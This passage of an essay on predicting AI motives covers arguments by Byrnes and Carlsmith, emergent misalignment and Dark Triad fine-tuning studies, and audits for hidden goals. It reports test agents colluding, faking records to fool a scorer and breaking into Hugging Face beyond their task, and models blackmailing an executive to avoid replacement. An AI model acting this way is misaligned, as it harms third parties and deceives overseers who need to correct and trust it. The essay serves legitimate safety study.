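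If the buyer is the man or the sand-counter, she can assume that it dislikes pain and would rather be rich than poor. But partly shared values can also make her careless. The sand-counter might deal fairly with her for ten years, feel real remorse over a late payment, and then betray her for access to a beach. She would have been right about its guilt and loyalty, but wrong to assume that no motive unknown to her could outweigh them. Learning about this one passion would help her more than observing another ten years of ordinary trade.

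If she doesn't know which kind of buyer she has, a successful threat or bargain is poor evidence of shared values, because it could work on all three kinds. A better test would be whether the buyer returns an overpayment that it thinks she will never notice. The man with psychopathy and the paperclip agent would probably keep it. Returning it would be some evidence of a conscience, unless the buyer suspected a test.

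### What remains unpredictable

Convergent goals indicate what an agent is likely to acquire or protect, but not what it will do next. An agent that wants paperclips, one that wants digits of pi and one that wants to shelter stray cats might all begin by earning money and guarding their power supplies. An observer might not be able to tell them apart until they started spending the money, and by then it might be too late to stop them.

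The mill owner also can't predict exactly how the agent will get what it needs. Bostrom warns that a superintelligent agent might find plans that don't occur to us, or exploit physical effects that nobody has discovered. If she guards her warehouse because she knows the agent wants her wire, it might instead quietly buy the bank that holds her mortgage.

Convergent goals also don't show what an agent would give up. Most agents have some reason to want resources and to survive, but an observer who knows only this can't say how much money an agent would require to accept a ten per cent risk of destruction, because that depends on what the money is for. An agent that could achieve its whole purpose tomorrow with enough money might accept almost any risk of being destroyed the day after.

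It is especially hard to predict when an agent will stop. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips may keep working after it has made them because, as Bostrom points out, it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The doubt falls to 0.1 per cent, then to 0.01 per cent, but never reaches zero. If the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking, it will go on checking for ever and may gather more resources to check with.

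A slight dislike of checking would change this. If the agent disliked each check as much as a 0.005 per cent chance of failure, it would stop after three, because the fourth would reduce the chance of failure by only 0.0009 percentage points. An observer could know that the agent wants 32 paperclips without knowing whether it will stop within the hour or never stop, because that depends on a slight dislike she has had no opportunity to notice.

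## Whether AI motives resemble human ones

The paperclip agent has no human motives because Bostrom imagined it without any. It is less clear whether the AI systems people use have them. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing before being trained for specific jobs, and they may pick up something like human motives in the process.

### Two kinds of training

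Developers first train a language model to predict text, by showing it passages of human writing and adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that comes next. To predict a letter of complaint, the model has to learn something about how annoyed people behave. It can then write such a letter by producing the words it predicts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible AI systems modelled on the brain, calls this imitative learning in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

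The developers then train the model by reinforcement, which means letting it try different responses and making those that score well more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

Training on human text and training by reinforcement can pull a model in different directions. Human text teaches the model many personas, which are human-like characters that it can produce and act from. Later training makes one of them, usually a helpful assistant, its normal character. But reinforcement may also teach it to do whatever earns a high score, including things that no helpful assistant would do.

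Suppose a company uses a language model to answer complaints, and its score in training is the chance that the customer marks the complaint as resolved. Common methods of reinforcement favour high scores but penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each response after training is proportional to

old probability × exp(k × score),

where k measures how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to the original. The table gives an invented example with three possible responses.

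| Response | Score | Probability before reinforcement | After, if k = 10 | After, if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a refund | 0.6 | 90% | 51% | Under 0.01% |
| Falsely says the problem is fixed | 0.8 | 9% | 38% | 6% |
| Threatens to close the customer's account | 0.9 | 1% | 11% | 94% |

Before reinforcement, the model behaves like a human clerk, so anyone who knows how clerks behave can predict it. If k is 50, a person predicting the model's behaviour would do better to ignore how clerks behave and ask what makes customers mark a complaint as resolved. If k is 10, she needs both kinds of knowledge, and she may not know what k is. A real company would presumably penalise threats, but it can only penalise misbehaviour it has noticed or foreseen.

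### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes argues that an AI system able to run innovative companies for years, or found new sciences, would not do so by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate what skilled people would do, or it may want some outcome and search for actions that bring it about. He calls this second approach consequentialism.

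A system that imitates people picks up human restraint, because most of the people it copies are restrained. A system that searches for ways to reach an outcome has no such source of restraint. If its goal is for a person to be happy, it may find that drugging her by force is most likely to work. If its trainers punish the lies they catch, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant will recognise this behaviour. He doesn't object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

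Byrnes thought in early 2026 that language models got nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing, and that this was why they weren't ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started with no science and invented everything from writing to linear algebra. To do something similar, the models would have to keep some of their new ideas and discard others. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up until they were talking nonsense. If they tested ideas against some measure of success, they would learn more and more from that measure, and the influence of human writing would fade.

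In the complaints example, this is like letting k rise for centuries. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to be ruthless whether it comes from language models or, as he thinks more likely, from a different kind of AI.

Most people are not ruthless, even though they also search for actions that achieve outcomes. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution gave them social instincts. He hopes programmers will find an equivalent for AI and is working on one, but he says nobody yet knows how to build it.

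### A built-in reward for approval

Many people find Byrnes's prediction bizarre. He thinks this is because one human motive is so common that people forget it is there. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he calls it Approval Reward. On his account, the brain has a built-in reward system that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The same system makes people feel good when someone paying attention to them seems pleased, and bad when that person seems displeased. The feeling extends to imagined audiences, so people may be proud of keeping a promise that nobody else knows about.

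Byrnes thinks that someone saving up for a car is usually enjoying herself already, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends how it is going, even though she seems to be putting up with something unpleasant now for a reward later. People are so used to others enjoying their plans in this way that they distrust anyone who follows a long plan without visible approval for it. When a man says he has taken a highly paid job to give the money away, they tend to assume that he really wants the salary and the status.

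Byrnes contrasts this with the rewards that programmers normally give machines. If a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices the robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, but not to take pride in following the rules.

If Byrnes is right, people will misjudge how an agent without Approval Reward would change. People think it normal for someone's values to change over a lifetime, partly because they admire those who change for the better. But an agent that only wanted to cure cancer would have an instrumental reason to keep wanting that until it succeeded. People also expect reflection to improve a person, since someone who thinks about his behaviour often sides with the desires he is proud of against his cravings. Byrnes thinks an agent without Approval Reward would come out of such reflection with the same desires and better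 plans for satisfying them.

This would also make simulation harder than it looked. A predictor can replace her own beliefs and desires with the agent's, but she still runs them through her own decision-making, which may include Approval Reward. She might pretend to want nothing but paperclips, imagine telling a lie to get some, and still feel a slight reluctance that has nothing to do with the agent. If she notices the reluctance, she can learn to discount it, as people learn to discount guilt when they predict what someone with psychopathy will do.

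The evidence for all this is thin. Byrnes suggests that the mechanism centres on a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and he supports his account of people's intuitions mainly with everyday examples. That account could still be right even if he has the anatomy wrong.

Language models imitate people who care about approval, so they act to some extent as if they cared about it too. Byrnes doesn't know whether this behaviour would last as the models became more capable. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote it in.

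Human-like social drives might not keep an AI agent honest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent system might think of lies that nobody could discover, so it would have no such scene to picture. On the other hand, some people are guided by how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never catch them. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether this problem is real.

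### Objections from Byrnes's readers

Several readers questioned whether imitation and the search for outcomes are the only routes to great ability. Byrnes replied that conventional programming is another, though he doubts it leads to superintelligence, and that he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. This is fair evidence about the methods researchers have now, but weak evidence about methods they haven't found.

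One reader argued that a system that imitated people well enough would also imitate how they invent things, and might keep their restraint while doing it. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, an imaginary student who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to work out a subject nobody has studied. Researchers can test this, and the answer may change as models improve. The same reader pointed out that reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of training.

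Another reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep a system's character good by training it for character throughout its learning. The system could also check what it learned against the values it already had, much as people interpret new experiences through their own values. In the complaints example, this means adding good character to the score. A high value of k would then do no harm, as long as the score measured character correctly. Byrnes fears that the score would measure only the appearance of good character, so stronger training would make the system better at hiding bad character. The same worry applies to a reader's suggestion that customers will refuse to buy unsafe systems, because customers would need to know which systems are unsafe.

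One reader objected that selection would favour sincerity. He said that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could, he would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading one another. Under similar pressure, evolution produced mostly people who really care. Developers can watch an AI system more closely than friends watch each other, and can run experiments on it.

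Byrnes replied that a schemer can copy anything that works for a sincere agent, so sincerity gives no advantage. He also does not think it is hard to keep two stories straight, since people do it whenever they discuss a television character and the actor who plays her. Research on lie detection supports him, because it shows that people are poor at judging whether strangers are lying. But it is less relevant to friends, who have years to compare what someone says with what he does. Byrnes accepts that looking inside a system might help, but warns that training it against bad thoughts could teach it to hide them.

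When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a language model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any human text, did not behave like a psychopath. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved decently after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

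### Carlsmith's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are as pessimistic as Byrnes, for somewhat different reasons. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good scores, and that the same drives in a much more powerful system would lead to human extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to them in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic.

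Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, even if no human has that motive. By this standard, an agent that wants only to make paperclips has a human-like motive, as long as it means by "paperclip" what people mean. This distinction matters for prediction because an agent can describe a strange goal if people have words for it, but even an honest agent may be unable to explain a goal that depends on a concept people lack.

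Carlsmith doubts that the concepts of language models are very strange. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns from human text what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them so early makes it more likely to form motives based on them.

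He also looks at how models have misbehaved. Some have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hidden their abilities or resisted being shut down. When he wrote, they had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or preventing harm. Others had switched from one human-like persona to another, and a few may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

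This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people looking for a motive tend to find one they already know, as the guard did with the intruder. Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange to anyone who really understood them, and he found some of the private reasoning that models wrote during tests creepy.

Carlsmith's main argument is that strange motives may be tolerable in the kind of system he wants, which follows instructions and rejects rogue options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The same motives would be disastrous in a system free to reshape the world as it liked, because even a small difference in values could lead to a world that people would hate. Rejecting an option is more like recognising a cat in a photograph than like producing the most cat-like image possible. A program can recognise nearly all the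 cats it is shown even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, but the difference would show up much more if it tried to create the perfect cat.

He illustrates this with an AI system that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose schmonesty forbids false statements but lets the system keep quiet about anything it hasn't been asked. A wire seller could rely on what a schmonest buyer told her, and she could protect herself by asking more questions. If she thought the buyer was honest, she would predict its behaviour correctly until it withheld something she hadn't asked about, such as the collapse of its bank.

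Carlsmith admits that getting a system to reject rogue options is harder than it sounds. A system that wants some outcome badly may find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover. It will override the prohibitions if they carry too little weight, but too much weight may make it too cautious to be useful. He points out that these problems would arise even if the system's idea of honesty were exactly the same as ours.

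He also concedes that strangeness makes it harder for people to predict how a system's motives will apply in a new case. A system could therefore be safe and still surprise people often. An observer who had watched it reject a hundred rogue options would know less about how it would respond to the next one than if it had used human concepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already published an answer to the objection that current systems behave strangely only in extreme cases. They argue that a superintelligent system would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Their favourite example is human beings, many of whom showed by using condoms that they didn't want as many descendants as possible. For most of history, someone who watched people have sex and raise families might have thought that they did.

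Carlsmith replies that the change need not be so sudden. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, and then test it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with more. This seems sensible, but it requires developers to know which options are dangerous and that the system isn't behaving well just to pass the tests. Carlsmith says he is very worried about that kind of pretence. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find safer methods. He thinks relying on a superintelligence with strange drives would be extremely dangerous.

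### Training that changes a whole character

Experiments on personas support Carlsmith's view that a model that misbehaves may do so in a familiar way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with security flaws and no warning about them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

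They also trained a model on similar code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change in the first model. A natural interpretation is that the first model learned to act like someone who would secretly give people dangerous code, and who is unpleasant in other ways too. But most of its answers were still harmless, so it had not fully taken on that character.

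Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, describe several later studies that support the same conclusion. In one, models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions later produced hate speech. Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that correspond to a "bad persona" and become active after narrow training of this kind. Chen and colleagues identified patterns of activity that correspond to particular character traits, which they call persona vectors. The last two studies looked inside the model, so they are better evidence for personas than studies of its answers alone.

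Lulla and colleagues deliberately tried to give language models bad characters. They trained the models to give the highest-scoring answers on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure three human traits known as the Dark Triad, which are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically). They used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all older than today's best. The smallest training set had only 36 examples. They also trained versions of each model to give the opposite answers, which made 56 trained versions in all.

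They then gave the models a different questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas, and a task in which lying would earn money at someone else's expense. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three traits.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on all three traits |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.57 |
| Machiavellianism, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.99 |
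| Accepted harm that would serve a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Accepted harm that would not serve a greater good | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 |

The higher questionnaire scores are not very surprising, because the new questionnaire asked about the same traits in different words. The results on the dilemmas and the lies are more impressive, since the training examples contained no instructions to lie or to approve of harm. Even so, the tests only measured the models' answers about what they would do in imaginary situations. Lulla and colleagues add that training on such short answers left the models less able to follow ordinary instructions.

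Lulla and colleagues also gave similar tests to 318 adults online and claim that the trained models mirror people with the same traits, but this claim is less well supported. Models trained only on psychopathy scored higher for Machiavellianism (3.96) than for psychopathy (3.58), and those trained on narcissism also scored highest for Machiavellianism. The models seem to have acquired a generally nasty character more than a particular disorder. The researchers say that narcissistic models told more selfish lies, as narcissistic people do, but their statistical model of the human results predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average would have. They also name pleasure in other people's suffering as the central link between the three traits, although a lack of sympathy was more central in their analysis.

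The experiments show that a little training can change a model's behaviour in many situations at once, and that the changes go together roughly as they would in a human character. A person who sees such a model behave badly in one situation can therefore use what she knows about bad people to guess how it will behave in others, which she could not do with the paperclip agent.

### Comparing AI with psychopaths

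Byrnes calls his imagined superintelligence a sociopath, a word many people use for someone with psychopathy. The comparison is a good one with respect to restraint, because guilt and pity would not hold back the agent Byrnes describes. An observer simulating that agent can therefore leave out those motives, as she would when simulating a man with psychopathy.

Someone who models an AI system on a man would go wrong if she assumed it shared all his traits. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI system that searches for outcomes need not share his boredom, vanity or fear of prison. It might do the same dull task for ever, let someone else take the credit, and accept its own destruction if that served its goal. It also need not be impulsive, as many people with psychopathy are, so it might go a very long time without giving itself away by boasting or losing patience.

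Such a system need not even be selfish. Byrnes considers rewarding AI for other people's pleasure, which he calls Sympathy Reward, and warns that this reward alone could lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Unlike a man with psychopathy, who gives other people's feelings little weight, this system would care enormously about their feelings but not at all about whether they agreed to their treatment. It would change its plans if it had evidence that they were miserable, but not because they objected. Hardly any human is like that, and calling the system a "sociopath" is misleading.

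Comparing AI motives to human ones works better when a language model has taken on a villain's persona. Because the model learned the character from human writing, it may show the villain's vanity and boredom as well as his cruelty, and may even talk as if it were afraid of prison.

The two cases call for different predictions. Suppose the company's complaints model starts to threaten customers. If it has taken on the character of a bully, it will probably be unpleasant elsewhere too, such as when an employee asks it for a birthday message for a colleague. If it has only learned that threats get complaints marked as resolved, it may write a charming message and then go back to threatening customers.

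## How well people predict AI systems in practice

A manager who uses a language model to answer complaints has to predict both what it can do and what it will choose to do. She may know that it can write a frightening letter without knowing whether it will. Researchers have compared people's forecasts of ability with the performance of real models, but their studies of motives have mostly asked people what they expect of an AI system, without checking whether those expectations are right.

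### Forecasts of ability

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people infer a model's other abilities from one of its answers. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

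For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI system's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did revise their estimate, they followed a pattern that a small language model could learn. By this model's estimates, people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one. Getting an easy question wrong also seemed to affect people's estimates more than getting one right. We judge other people in the same way, assuming that someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus.

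The rule is less reliable for language models. Meta's Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football match but not in another, although the two questions were worded almost identically. In both cases, people who had seen the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

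A better model can give worse results when people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so it gets a third of them wrong.

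Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. If people thought a model had probability b of answering a question correctly, it scored b when it was right and α × (1 − b) when it was wrong. α sets how much wrong answers count, and the researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the lowest (0.466). When α was 99, as it might be for medical advice, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 compared with 0.379).

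Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal is real but small, since all eight scores at the strict setting lie within 0.013 of one another. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Scores of about 0.38 therefore mean that people were overconfident about every model, giving it on average a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly.

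The small language model, which had learned from the earlier judgements, estimated the beliefs used in this last step. The models are also long out of date, and people have had more practice with AI since, so the figures are weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a system from 2026. The figures concern only what a model can do.

### Choosing differently against a machine

Economists use a simple game to measure what people expect of one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should pick about 33. If she expects the others to work this out too, she should pick 22, and if she expects everyone to repeat this reasoning indefinitely, she should pick 0. Zero usually loses against ordinary people because most of them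 stop after a step or two.

In 2025, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes reported an experiment in which the same people played this kind of game for money against other people and against language models. The players chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero. The shift came largely from players who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and to be inclined to cooperate.

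People are predicting a language model's ability when they expect it to reason well, and its motives when they expect it to cooperate. Both predictions show that people have an idea of what language models are like and don't simply project their own approach onto them. The people who reason better also act on this idea. It may still be wrong, since zero is a good choice only if the models also pick numbers close to zero.

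### Expecting intelligent machines to be moral

Most people seem to link intelligence and goals, although Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats them as separate. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies in which nearly 4,000 participants in Britain consistently expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

In one of the studies, 362 people read about either an imaginary system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In both cases, the agent began with low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. The researchers told participants that intelligence meant only skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals were. Before and after the change, participants rated the agent's moral competence (such as whether it understood moral norms and could foresee harm) and its moral motivation (such as whether it wanted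 to help others and avoid hurting them).

Participants reasonably expected competence to increase, since an agent that is better at achieving its goals will probably be better at foreseeing the effects of its actions. But they also expected moral motivation to increase, and their ratings of it on a seven-point scale rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. They also trusted OmegaAI much more after the change, while their trust in Tom stayed about the same.

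The larger increase for the machine is less certain than the increase itself. Participants may have thought that a stupid machine had few or no motives, which would leave its rating more room to rise. In a later study, 365 people stated directly how much they expected each trait to change, and they expected the same increase in moral motivation for both agents. They also expected both agents to become more dangerous, so people can apparently believe that an intelligent machine will mean well and still be wary of what it could do.

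Myers and Everett accept that more capable current AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this to the effort developers put into training for good behaviour. People who attribute the agreement to intelligence itself may therefore predict today's systems correctly, but for the wrong reason, and would be wrong about a capable model released without such training.

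A single word in a description can also change what people expect of an AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Calling it sentient did more than calling it autonomous to persuade people that it had a mind and that AI deserved moral concern, but autonomy did more to make them see AI as a threat. Participants generalised from one imaginary system when they judged the threat from AI as a whole. They also took sentience as a sign of autonomy, although a system could feel pain without being able to act on its own.

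Developers and advertisers choose such words freely, so people's expectations of a system may depend more on its marketing than on its behaviour. Neither set of experiments can show how accurate participants' expectations were, because OmegaAI and the other systems were fictional.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent's task was to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

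The first explanation for the break-in, which The Decoder attributed to OpenAI, was that OpenAI's agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises. Most people would find this easy to accept, because a student who breaks into a teacher's office the night before an exam is usually looking for the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

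The best evidence for this is that, within hours of making contact, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped then. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so to get a flag accepted they still needed to know what the scorer looked at.

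Proper solutions would not have helped many of the agents either. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and many agents were confident that theirs was one of these. METR also found that from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the agents' activity on the shared message board concerned ways to deceive the scorer, and that the attack grew out of this work.

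The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check on how they obtained their flags, so the flags they already had would probably have passed. Someone who knew this and assumed that the agents did too would have made the same mistake as many people in the violin experiment, and would have found the agents' behaviour senseless or attributed it to malice.

Learning how the scorer worked was an instrumental goal, but METR's judgement doesn't identify the goal it served. Wanting a passing score would explain some of what the agents did, but some of them risked failing their own exercises to collect information that could help only the others. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher noted that OpenAI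 had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this inclination.

The agents' generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments cancelled its version minutes before finishing, because it thought the danger to its own exercise outweighed the benefit. Someone who assumed the agents were selfish cheats could have predicted that cancellation but not the sacrifices, while assuming they were loyal comrades would have predicted only the sacrifices.

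METR calls its answers preliminary. The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR therefore warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

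About 7 per cent of the records also contained entries the agents had faked, though those METR found were small and obvious tests. After the incident, OpenAI had cut off access to the internal model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not question it. For example, they could not tell it that the scorer checked only the flag and see whether it still focused on the scorer.

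The judgement about the scorer still seems fairly safe, because it fits what the agents had and what they lacked as well as what they wrote. The claim that they wanted to help their peers depends more on their own words. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which rules out one motive but does not identify another.

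One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that parts of the incident had surprised her. This is only an anecdote, but few people have spent more time than she has thinking about how such agents behave.

### Other evidence of motives

People's social instincts can suggest motives for an AI system, but they need other evidence to choose between those motives. They can get some by putting the system in many situations that differ in a single respect. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 language models in a fictional company where the model could read the staff's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him. None did so when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal.

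The comparison shows what prompted the blackmail, since a model with a general taste for cruelty might have blackmailed the executive in either case. But the models could sometimes tell that the situation was artificial. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If a system behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results may be partly due to that suspicion.

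Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and observers can read it. By reading it, METR learned that the agents that faked entries in their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer. In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering their records concerned the scorer, not human overseers. An observer who saw only the fake entries could easily have concluded that the agents were hiding from people.

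The agents wrote about all this openly in their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read it. METR suspects this is because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what their reasoning contains. If so, developers could end this openness by changing that policy, and Byrnes warns that training against bad thoughts could teach a system to hide them. Reasoning can also become harder to use for other reasons. METR's investigators sometimes could not tell what a passage meant, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning it gave overseers less help in spotting misbehaviour.

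Interpretability researchers read a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts, to try to avoid relying on the model's words. The studies that found a "bad persona" inside a language model used this method. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it could help uncover a model's hidden motive. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic scorers used in training would favour, including things no user would want, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it.

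Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging, because the goal was so strange that nobody would have guessed it by imagining being the model. But the successful teams also used the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. They also knew that there was something to find. A team that examines an ordinary model and finds nothing can't be sure whether the model has no hidden goal or the team missed it.
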